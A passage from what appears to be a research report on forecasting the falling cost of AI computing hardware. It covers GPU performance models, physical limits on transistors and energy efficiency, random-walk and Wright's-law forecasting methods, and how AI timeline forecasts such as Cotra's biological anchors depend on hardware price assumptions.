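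If research effort stopped growing and productivity kept falling at 6.8% a year, the growth rate would halve in about ten years, lengthening the doubling time from two years to four. This projection is somewhat pessimistic. Bloom and colleagues suspect that productivity fell so fast because the industry expanded its research so quickly. AI spending also now pays for more chip research, and AI may do some of that research.

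New processes also take longer to introduce. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the factories and reach large-scale production, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). Chip prices in 2030 therefore depend in large part on decisions TSMC has already made.

### A model of when GPUs stop getting faster

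Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 how far GPUs could improve before transistors become too small to shrink. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They considered 21 features and found that two explain 95% of the variation in FP32 speed:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Process size, the manufacturing generation in nanometers, halved every 4.8 years, while the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years. The speed figures exclude tensor cores.

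The forecast for the fastest GPUs then goes as follows:

1. Extend the past trend in process size.
2. Draw a smallest workable transistor at random and hold the size there once the trend reaches it. The distribution is a log-normal one shifted to the right by 0.5 nanometers. Its median is 1.5 nanometers, and 90% of draws fall between about 0.9 and 2.8. Almost none fall below 0.7, not much more than the width of a silicon atom.
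3. Extend the trend in the number of cores. After transistors stop shrinking, a chip of the same size can fit more cores only if each core uses fewer transistors.
4. Draw a minimum number of transistors per core, with a median of about 1.3 million and a 90% range of 0.6 to 3.1 million. The lowest number in the data was 600,000, and GPUs used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million.
5. Once a chip reaches that minimum, hold its speed constant.
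6. Repeat 1,000 times.

In the median run of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and GPU speed stops rising in 2033. Most runs reach their maximum speed between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They conclude that improving GPUs of the current type will become much harder around the mid-2030s.

They also express the ceiling as 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but that is the total a GPU would perform in three years. Dividing that total by the price of a $2,000 gaming card gives 5 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

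### How the model has done since 2022

The model's trend, in which the speed of top GPUs doubles every 2.7 years, has held up well. NVIDIA's best gaming cards went from 36 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 (the RTX 3090) to 105 trillion in early 2025 (the RTX 5090), a doubling every 2.8 years. Its data-center GPUs went from 19.5 trillion with the A100 to 75 trillion with the B300, a doubling every 2.6 years, though nearly all of that gain came with the H100. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds slightly faster growth across AI hardware in general.

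The predicted ceiling on performance has been less accurate, because the bottom of its range was too low. AMD's MI300X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2023, and the RTX 5090 has also passed 10¹⁴. Both chips use processes of about 5 nanometers, so they reached these speeds well before the supposed end of miniaturization.

Designers haven't moved toward simpler cores either. The number of transistors per ordinary core rose from 4.7 million in the H100 to more than 10 million in the B300, because NVIDIA used the extra transistors mainly for tensor cores and other parts that the model ignores. FP32 speed on ordinary cores could therefore reach the model's ceiling with little effect on AI developers.

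The model's biggest weakness is its limit on process size. Process names have long since stopped matching any dimension on the chip. On a "3-nanometer" chip, neighboring transistor gates are about 48 nanometers apart. Going by name, TSMC will pass the model's median limit of 1.5 nanometers two years early. It plans volume production of A14, nominally 1.4 nanometers, in 2028, after trial production in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*). A13 and A12 are due in 2029.

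A reader made this objection in the online discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance* and suggested using transistor density instead. The model's creators acknowledge that process size is a made-up quantity but found that it had closely tracked real transistor dimensions in the past. They also said in the discussion that they expected progress to slow rather than stop, and that they had wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar but found prices too hard to predict.

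### The limit on energy efficiency

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, approached the limits through energy instead of size. CMOS is the standard transistor technology of today's chips. An operation uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × wires × voltage²)

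They estimated how low each quantity could go for a 4-bit operation:

| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of the wires, per meter | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
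| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The low estimate for the number of switches comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors and switches about a tenth of them at a time. The high estimate allows for the control circuits that real chips need. At the middle of every range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so better transistors alone could save only about half of the energy.

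Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication needs roughly 16 times the circuitry, so the equivalent limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so efficiency could rise about 207-fold. Ho and colleagues put the plausible range at 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

One cited estimate is that the energy efficiency of GPUs doubles about every 2.7 years. At that pace, the 207-fold gain would run out around 2043, 21 years after the H100's release. The range is 2037 to 2049, later than the end date in the GPU model.

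The estimate of the remaining room for improvement depends on how performance is converted between number formats. NVIDIA's B300 performs roughly 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, about a 400th of the limit. Real chips gain less from short formats than the conversion factor of 16 implies, so comparing 4-bit performance directly leaves about twice as much room as converting from another format does.

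Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computation, but it limits how cheap computation can get. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on an H100. A dollar spent on the chip buys 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if the chip runs at full speed for four years. So even if H100s were free, computation would be only about 13 times cheaper. At the efficiency limit, a dollar of electricity would buy about 10²² FLOP.

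### The argument that physical limits will end the price decline

The case for an end to cheaper computation has three premises:

1. Transistors will soon be as small as they can get.
2. When transistors stop shrinking, chips will stop getting faster.
3. When chips stop getting faster, computation will stop getting cheaper.

Transistors can't shrink forever, but it's uncertain when they will reach their limit. *The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023) gives two reasons to expect it around 2030. First, random heat fluctuations can switch very small transistors on or off. One estimate is that this happens at gate lengths of 4 to 5 nanometers. Second, the light used to print circuits can't resolve much finer features. Constantin cites a prediction by Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's technology roadmap, that printing with light will reach its limit around 2029.

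The gains in TSMC's schedule have become small, though it doesn't show a sudden stop at that date. The step from 2 nanometers to A14 takes nearly three years. If every such step added 20% to density, doubling it would take about ten years, compared with two years under Moore's law. Performance would rise somewhat faster than density, because A14 also runs 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or uses 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. The first premise is therefore close to true for forecasting purposes, even if transistors are still shrinking in 2035.

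The link between smaller transistors and faster AI chips is weaker than it looks. *Defying Moore* estimates how much a chip would gain from moving from 12 to 3 nanometers with no change in design. For a large language model, it assumes that 64% of the running time goes to calculation, 26% to moving data to and from memory, and 10% to delays. The smaller transistors speed up calculation 14.5-fold and cut the delays by a factor of about 2.6, but they don't make the separate memory chips any faster:

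speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

By Moore's law, three generations should have brought an eightfold gain. In the article's simulations, a specialized design on the old 12-nanometer process outperformed the A100 and the H100. Nobody has built this chip, but the results fit the history of the P100 and H100, in which better design contributed more than the increase in transistors per dollar.

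Specialization also has limits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. The H100 has 148,000 for every FP16 operation per cycle. If a third of them serve FP16 work, each operation still uses about ten times the minimum. Designers might therefore get up to ten times more computation from the same transistors, but probably less, because a chip also needs circuits to control the multipliers and supply them with data. The separate gain from shorter number formats is also nearly used up.

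Stacking transistors in layers is the most popular way around the size limit. Constantin expected it to raise density at least tenfold by 2030, which now looks very optimistic. More importantly, stacking raises the number of transistors per unit of area rather than per dollar, since the manufacturer still has to make every layer. It saves money mainly by shortening wires and bringing memory closer to the processor. Two active layers also produce twice the heat under the same surface, so the efficiency limit restricts how much computation a stack can do.

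New kinds of device could avoid both limits. Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes optical and analog computing, memory that calculates in place, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that energy efficiency could improve about a hundredfold with current technology and about a millionfold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Reversible computing could go beyond that limit. But none of these devices is close to replacing ordinary chips, so a forecast for the 2030s shouldn't count on them. Optical switches, for instance, can be far faster than transistors, but the channels that carry the light are hundreds of nanometers wide.

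The step from performance to price is the weakest part of the argument, because prices could keep falling even if new chips were no faster than old ones. Competitors would have time to catch up, and NVIDIA would find it hard to defend its margin of about 75%. Selling at cost would cut prices to a quarter of their current level. Owners would also keep their chips longer, for up to twelve years by Epoch AI's formula, because there would be no better chips to replace them with.

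An H100 shows how much this could save. At $30,000 and four years of use, the chip costs $7,500 a year, and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $610. If the chip's price were $7,500 and it were used for twelve years, its annual cost would be $625, with electricity unchanged. The total would fall from about $8,100 a year to $1,240, making computation about 6.5 times cheaper without any improvement in the chip. This estimate excludes servers and buildings, and it assumes that the chips survive for twelve years.

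Factories would last longer as well. By Bajarin's figure, a factory that makes 50,000 wafers a month costs $29 billion, which is about $9,700 per wafer when spread over five years. Spread over ten years, it would be about $4,800, a saving of about 16% on a $30,000 wafer. This would reduce the cost of an AI chip only slightly, since silicon accounts for little of that cost, but factories for memory and packaging could make similar savings. Larger production runs may lower costs further, as Wright's law implies.

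These gains can happen only once, but they are large. A 6.5-fold fall in cost equals about seven years of progress when FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. If that fall were spread over the 15 years after chips stopped improving, FLOP per dollar would still grow about 13% a year, doubling every five to six years.

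## Extrapolating the trend with statistical models

Physical limits put only loose bounds on the price of computation over the next ten years, so forecasters usually start by extending the past trend. If price-performance keeps doubling every 2.46 years, the rate Epoch AI found in its 2022 study of 470 GPUs, a dollar will buy about 17 times as much computation in ten years. To estimate how far off that number could be, forecasters also need a model of how progress deviates from its trend.

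Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, proposed such a model and tested it on the cost histories of 53 technologies. In the example below, the model puts a 90% range of about 6-fold to 46-fold around the 17-fold estimate. Uncertainty in the doubling time alone would give a range of only 13-fold to 22-fold.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

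ln(cost next year) = ln(cost this year) + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K. The same equation works for price-performance, except that the drift is positive instead of negative.

With a straight line fitted to the same data, a good year is a temporary departure, and the next year's cost should be back near the line. In a random walk, the gain is permanent and progress continues from the new level, so shocks add up and the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes.

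For a forecast t years ahead, using m past yearly changes, the error in the logarithm has this variance:

variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each adds K² to the variance, so t of them add K²t. The second comes from estimating the drift as the average of m past changes, which gives the estimate a variance of K²/m. Over t steps the error in the drift is multiplied by t, so it adds K²t²/m to the variance of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period covered by the data. At longer horizons, the second term is larger.

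### The test on past data

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

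The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks, meaning that a good year tends to follow a good year. AI chips could easily behave this way, since buyers take more than a year to switch to a new generation. If each year's change also includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, the variance becomes:

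variance = K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (t + t²/m) − 2θ]

When t and m are large, this is roughly the simple formula multiplied by (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²). A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors best, which makes the multiplier about 1.9. The average θ estimated from individual technologies was only 0.25, but each technology's history is too short to estimate θ well.

The test is good evidence that the method gives reasonable error bars for a typical technology. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, because only four of the 53 technologies are computing or electronic hardware. Farmer and Lafond also selected the technologies with hindsight. For example, they dropped nuclear power, which became more expensive, but a forecaster in the past might have expected it to get cheaper. Even among the technologies they kept, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

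### A ten-year forecast

The calculation below uses the 2.46-year doubling time, 15 years of data and an assumed K of 0.15, with independent shocks:

1. The drift is ln 2 ÷ 2.46 = 0.282 a year, or 2.82 over ten years. The median gain is e^2.82, or 16.7-fold.
2. The horizon term is 10 + 10² ÷ 15 = 16.7.
3. The variance is 0.15² × 16.7 = 0.375, so the standard deviation is 0.61.
4. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. Here that is 1.01, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.01 = 2.74.
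5. Dividing and multiplying the median by 2.74 gives 6-fold and 46-fold.

The same calculation gives about a one in five chance that the gain will be less than tenfold. The table lists 90% intervals for other horizons and for correlated shocks with θ = 0.63.

| Years ahead | Median gain | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3-fold | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.1-fold | 2.2 to 7.7 | 1.8 to 9.4 |
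| 10 | 17-fold | 6 to 46 | 4.4 to 64 |
| 20 | 280-fold | 52 to 1,500 | 29 to 2,700 |

The much narrower range of 13-fold to 22-fold comes from the 95% interval for the fitted doubling time, 2.24 to 2.72 years. That interval leaves out future shocks and treats the 470 GPUs as independent evidence about the trend, although chips released in the same year share manufacturing processes, memory prices and competitors. The random walk is estimated from 15 yearly changes, which give a 90% range of 2.0 to 3.2 years for the doubling time, or 9-fold to 32-fold over ten years. Including future shocks widens this to 6-fold to 46-fold.

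The width of the forecast depends heavily on K. A value of 0.15 means that annual growth in price-performance falls between 14% and 54% in about two years out of three. Farmer and Lafond found this value for solar panels, but higher values for transistors (0.24), hard disks (0.32) and DRAM (0.38). Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically, and the line they fitted to this pattern gives a K of about 0.23 for a 2.46-year doubling time. With that value and correlated shocks, the ten-year interval runs from 2-fold to about 130-fold.

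A forecaster who estimates K from the same 15 years should also allow for error in K. Farmer and Lafond do this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. Here this widens the range only slightly, from 6–46 to about 5.7–49.

### A rough check against 2023 to 2025

The spending-weighted series for AI chips allows an informal test. A forecaster in early 2023 who used the 2.46-year doubling time, 15 years of data and a K of 0.15 would have predicted a median gain of 2.2-fold by late 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 3.4. Epoch AI's data show a 2.5-fold gain, well within that interval. An interval based only on uncertainty in the doubling time would have been 2.0 to 2.3, too low to include the actual gain.

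The same forecast would have looked poor in spring 2024. It implied a 1.4-fold gain by then, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.9, but the actual gain was about 1.07-fold.

The yearly figures suggest that a K of 0.15 is too low for AI chips, though they come from a single series that measures performance and price differently from the study that produced the trend. Performance per dollar was 23% higher for chips bought in 2024 than for those bought in 2023, and 91% higher in 2025 than in 2024. If K were 0.15, a gain as large as the one in 2025 should occur less than once a century.

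### Wright's law

The random walk uses time alone, as if chips would improve at the same rate whether manufacturers made a thousand of them or ten million. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes, proposed that cost depends on how many units a manufacturer has already built:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production then multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate b at 0.85 for transistors and 0.68 for DRAM, so each doubling cuts the cost of transistors by about 44% and the cost of DRAM by about 38%. The usual explanation for the decline is that manufacturers learn by making things.

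*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws by using them to forecast the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with a simple exponential trend in time close behind. A law using only annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. Combining several causes in one law did not improve the forecasts. A formula with both time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology is than from choosing the right law.

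The two leading laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r and cost falls at a steady logarithmic rate μ, the logarithm of cost falls by μ/r for each unit increase in the logarithm of production. This is Wright's law with b = μ/r. For transistors, cost fell at a rate of 0.498 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.582, a ratio of 0.86, which is almost the same as the b of 0.85 estimated directly.

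Irregular production would make the laws easier to tell apart, but adding up past output smooths out most of the irregularity. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly growth of hard disk production had a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for cumulative production. They show that when cumulative production grows at a constant rate, forecasts from Wright's law have the same error formula as the random walk. Even to match the random walk, a forecaster using Wright's law must know future production, which their test took from the historical record.

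### What a surge in production would do

AI chips may be an exception to steady growth. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It measures each quarter's sales in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, and fits an exponential trend to them. The data cover chips sold, some of which may not be running yet, and before 2024 they include only NVIDIA and Google.

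Suppose that cumulative production used to double every year while price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. The production rate is an assumption for illustration. Together, the two rates give a b of 0.282 ÷ 0.693 = 0.41. The table shows what each law predicts for price-performance if the growth of cumulative production then changes.

| Growth in cumulative production | Time trend | Wright's law |
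|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year | 33% a year | 11% a year |
| 2-fold a year (assumed past rate) | 33% a year | 33% a year |
| 2.5-fold a year | 33% a year | 45% a year |
| 3.3-fold a year | 33% a year | 62% a year |

With growth of 3.3-fold a year, Wright's law implies that price-performance doubles every 1.4 years, compared with 2.46 years under the time trend. But if AI spending stops growing, Wright's law predicts a sharp slowdown in hardware progress, while the time trend predicts none. This second difference may matter more for forecasts of the 2030s.

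Recent data don't settle which prediction is right. Price-performance grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is between the two predictions, but it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, when production was rising fastest. Wright's law could still hold if learning takes a few years to reach new designs. Costs can also fall without prices falling if manufacturers keep the savings during a shortage.

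It is also unclear which production to count. NVIDIA's AI chips come from the same factories as phone processors, and those factories had decades of experience before the AI boom. If most of the learning happens in chipmaking as a whole, a surge in AI chips adds much less to cumulative experience than is assumed in the table.

### Performance on both sides of the fit

Fitting Wright's law to computing capacity has a more basic problem, because the speed of each chip enters both sides:

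capacity sold = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip

cost per FLOP/s = price per chip ÷ FLOP/s per chip

Suppose manufacturers sell the same number of chips at the same price every year, and chip speed doubles every two years. The capacity sold then also doubles every two years, and the cost per FLOP/s halves. After many years, cumulative capacity doubles at that pace too. Wright's law would then fit the data perfectly with b = 1, even if learning from production contributed nothing to the faster designs.

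This effect is large in practice. Epoch AI estimates that between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, NVIDIA's quarterly sales rose 26-fold measured in H100-equivalents, but only 6.8-fold in number of chips. The remaining factor of 3.8 came from faster chips.

Using the number of chips avoids the double counting but does not separate cause from effect. Lafond and colleagues point out that a fall in price can itself raise production by attracting more buyers. Reading b as the effect of production on cost therefore overstates how much a surge in orders would speed up progress. This error matters a great deal in forecasts where spending surges or collapses, but hardly at all where production keeps growing as before.

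### Choosing the window

A forecast can depend heavily on how much of the past the forecaster uses. In the spending-weighted series, extending the full three-year trend for ten years gives a 54-fold gain. Extending only the 6% annual growth before mid-2024 gives a 1.8-fold gain, while extending the roughly 100% annual growth after that gives a gain of about 1,000-fold.

If the drift never changes, the longest window is best. Farmer and Lafond found that lengthening the window from 4 yearly changes to 16 reduced errors by about as much as the formula predicts for a constant drift. With three years of data and a K of 0.15, the horizon term for a ten-year forecast is 10 + 100 ÷ 3 = 43, compared with 16.7 with 15 years of data. This gives the 54-fold forecast a 90% interval of 11-fold to about 270-fold, which overlaps most of the 6-fold to 46-fold range from the longer trend. The recent speedup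 is therefore weak evidence that the long-run trend has changed.

AI computing capacity has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly 6-fold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.3-fold average since 2022 combines these two rates. The newer rate is the better starting point for a forecast, especially because capacity grew 2.6-fold in Epoch AI's latest one-year comparison. Growth from one quarter to the next can be far more erratic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

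### Structural breaks and ceilings

A long window helps only if the old data still describe the present. When the drift changes, which statisticians call a structural break, the random walk can fail badly. In Flamm's figures for Intel's desktop processors, speed on whole-number programs grew by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000. With those five years of data and a K of 0.15, the forecast for 2010 would have been a 97-fold gain, with a 90% interval of 25-fold to 370-fold. The actual gain was only about eightfold. Allowing for correlated shocks lowers the bottom of the interval to 17-fold, which is still above the actual gain.

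Farmer and Lafond's data also contain breaks, and their tests include the resulting errors. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is true on average across many technologies, but it gives limited reassurance about a forecast for just one, particularly when there are specific reasons to expect a change, such as the limit on how short number formats can get.

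The random walk also sets no upper limit on price-performance. This makes little difference to ten-year forecasts, but the 20-year interval with correlated shocks extends to a 2,700-fold gain. At the estimated efficiency limit of ordinary chips, a dollar of electricity would buy about 2,400 times as many FLOP as a dollar spent on an H100 buys over four years, so a 2,700-fold gain would be impossible even if the chips were free.

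Progress could also speed up. Nagy and colleagues found faster-than-exponential growth in computing, and two years later they suspected that a constant exponential trend would forecast less accurately than Wright's law over long periods.

### Mixing scenarios

One way to handle breaks is to forecast under several scenarios and weight each by its probability. For any gain x:

P(gain below x) = w₁ × P₁(gain below x) + w₂ × P₂(gain below x) + …

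Each w is the probability of a scenario, and each P comes from that scenario's forecast. The weights below are invented, and all three scenarios use the standard deviation of 0.61 from the ten-year example.

| Scenario | Weight | Median gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.46 years continues | 60% | 17-fold |
| Progress slows to a doubling every 5 years | 25% | 4-fold |
| Growth of 49% a year continues | 15% | 54-fold |

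The mixture has a median of 15-fold and a 90% interval of 2.4-fold to 74-fold. A single forecast from the average of the three growth rates would have almost the same median, 14-fold, but an interval of only 5-fold to 38-fold. The interval is narrower because averaging removes the differences between the scenarios, which are a large part of the uncertainty.

The weights are a matter of judgment and cannot be derived from past data. Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 to match errors that already included the effects of past breaks, so a forecaster who adds separate scenarios for breaks should use a smaller correction to avoid counting breaks twice. The example uses independent shocks for this reason.

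A scenario can also change its growth rate partway through. If growth of 49% a year lasted three more years and was followed by the 2.46-year doubling, the ten-year gain would be 3.3 × 7.2, or about 24-fold. Epoch AI used this approach to project the computation used to train AI models. Its simulations sampled both the growth rates and the date, 8 to 18 years ahead, when the recent fast growth would slow to a rate closer to Moore's law. A simulation can include a ceiling in the same way, as Epoch AI's model of GPU speed does.

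When nobody can defend how the scenarios should be weighted, it may be better to report them separately. Epoch AI published conservative and aggressive scenarios alongside its median one when it forecast how many AI models will exceed certain amounts of training computation. Each scenario has an 80% interval that covers uncertainty in hardware price-performance and other inputs that don't vary between scenarios. Readers can apply their own weights, but the forecast gives no overall probability.

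## How AI forecasts use hardware prices

Since the computation for a training run is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, the growth rates of the two add up as logarithms:

ln(growth in computation) = ln(growth in spending) + ln(growth in FLOP per dollar)

If the computation behind the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold, cheaper hardware accounts for about a fifth of the growth, measured in natural logarithms (0.34 of 1.61). *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) uses Epoch AI figures that give nearly the same share. In those figures, computation grows 4.6-fold a year, spending 2.6-fold and hardware cost-effectiveness at least 1.35-fold. Spending and cost-effectiveness together explain 3.5-fold growth, which leaves a factor of 1.3 unexplained. Longer training runs may account for it, since the same chips perform more computation if they train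 one model for longer.

Many forecasts also count better algorithms as extra computation and call the total "effective compute". Crox puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, which reduces hardware's share of the growth in effective compute to about an eighth. Over a few years, then, even a large error in predicted hardware prices can have little effect on the forecast.

### When training would become unaffordable

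In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long developers could afford the growth in computation used for the largest training runs. OpenAI had just estimated that this computation was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about elevenfold a year. Carey took two rates for the fall in the price of computation from AI Impacts. The long-run trend was a tenfold fall every 4 years, and the recent trend was a tenfold fall every 12 years.

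The most expensive system at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Carey thought it had cost about $10 million. He assumed a government could spend at most 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion. Training costs would reach that limit in 6.0 years if hardware prices fell quickly and in 4.9 years if they fell slowly.

Both figures are slightly too long because of a slip in the arithmetic. Carey used 0.97, the number of years computation took to grow tenfold, as if it were the growth in orders of magnitude per year. The correct calculation is:

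- fast price decline: 1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ 4 = 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, which reaches the limit in 5.5 years
- slow price decline: 1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ 12 = 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, which reaches it in 4.5 years

Either way, a threefold difference in how long prices take to fall tenfold moves the date by only about a year. Even new hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected would have delayed the date by just three to four years.

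Later estimates support the range. Since 2018, the main estimates of price-performance growth have been between 30% and 49% a year, or tenfold every 5.8 to 8.8 years. The elevenfold growth in computation did not last, so spending did not reach the budget limits when Carey projected.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They started from the rental price of Google's TPU v3, about $450 for one petaFLOPS-day of work (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), or 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at full speed. If prices stayed constant and the computation used in the largest training run doubled every 3.4 months, that run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026.

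Lohn and Musser first assumed a constant price. They then let FLOP per dollar double every four years, which moved the date to November 2026, and every two years, which moved it to May 2027. The delays are short because the trend required computation to double 3.5 times a year, while cheaper hardware provided at most half a doubling. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They were right, as computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 instead of more than elevenfold.

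Lohn and Musser's case for nearly flat prices was weaker. They noted that NVIDIA's A100 offered only 5% more FLOP/s per rental dollar than the V100 from three years earlier, but that figure applies to FP32 on ordinary cores. With tensor cores and FP16, the A100 ran at 312 trillion FLOP/s for $2.94 an hour and the V100 at 125 trillion for $2.48, so a dollar rented 2.1 times as much computation on the newer chip. Lohn and Musser knew that lower precision had sped up training but thought this source of progress was nearly exhausted. NVIDIA has since added two formats with even lower precision, FP8 and FP4.

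### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) looked much further ahead, to 2100, so its price assumption had more time to compound. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The report estimated the computation this would take from biological comparisons, such as the amount a human brain performs over a lifetime. It then projected what developers could afford:

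1. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020.
2. That amount doubles every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, and stops growing at 10²⁴.
3. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years or so until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, after which it grows by 3% a year.
4. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years.

Cotra's doubling time was a compromise between the recent slow fall in prices and the faster fall of earlier decades. Cotra thought the recent data more informative, but the faster trend had continued through several changes of technology, and extending a short slow period over 80 years seemed wrong. Cotra also expected a one-time gain from chips specialized for AI. Hadshar collects these arguments and Cotra's warnings about them in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra considered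 the hardware forecast the least robust in the report and wrote that "talking to a hardware expert could easily change my mind".

The 2.5-year doubling time has been fairly accurate so far. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU price performance*, published by Epoch AI, later found a doubling time of 2.46 years. Since 2023, price-performance has grown slightly faster than a 2.5-year doubling time implies.

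Cotra's ceiling is much harder to defend. At the estimated efficiency limit of ordinary chips, a dollar of electricity buys about 10²² FLOP. Cotra's trend passes that amount around 2061 and reaches its ceiling around 2078. The forecast after about 2061 therefore depends on much cheaper electricity or on technologies such as optical or reversible computing, which Cotra expected to contribute.

### Correcting the starting point

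In Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the starting price changed but the growth rate didn't. The original 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar was based on renting a V100 for about $1 an hour and using a third of its peak speed. Cotra made three corrections:

- The A100, already available in 2020, was 2 to 3 times as powerful.
- Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental price.
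- Utilization had risen from a third to about a half.

Together these factors raised the forecast for 2025 by about 9.4 times (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5), from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

A 9.4-fold error equals eight years of hardware progress at Cotra's growth rate. It shifts the date of transformative AI by less than that, because spending also grows and algorithms also improve. Hardware, spending and algorithms together provide about 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year, so correcting the error brings the date forward by roughly two and a half years. Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040, mostly for other reasons.

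The correction may have been too large. At the October 2025 contract rate of $1.70 an hour and 40% utilization, an H100 provided about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in FP16. A GB300 at the cheapest five-year rate, about $2.30 an hour, provides 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Both figures lie between Cotra's two forecasts for 2025. Counting 8-bit operations instead would double the figures and bring them within a factor of about two of the higher forecast.

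Hadshar, by contrast, found in 2023 that FLOP per dollar had already passed the higher forecast. The disagreement probably comes from how the price was calculated. Epoch AI's data at the time included a gaming card that provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, but that figure assumes the card runs at full speed for two years and excludes the cost of the server, building and electricity.

### The superforecasters' slower trend

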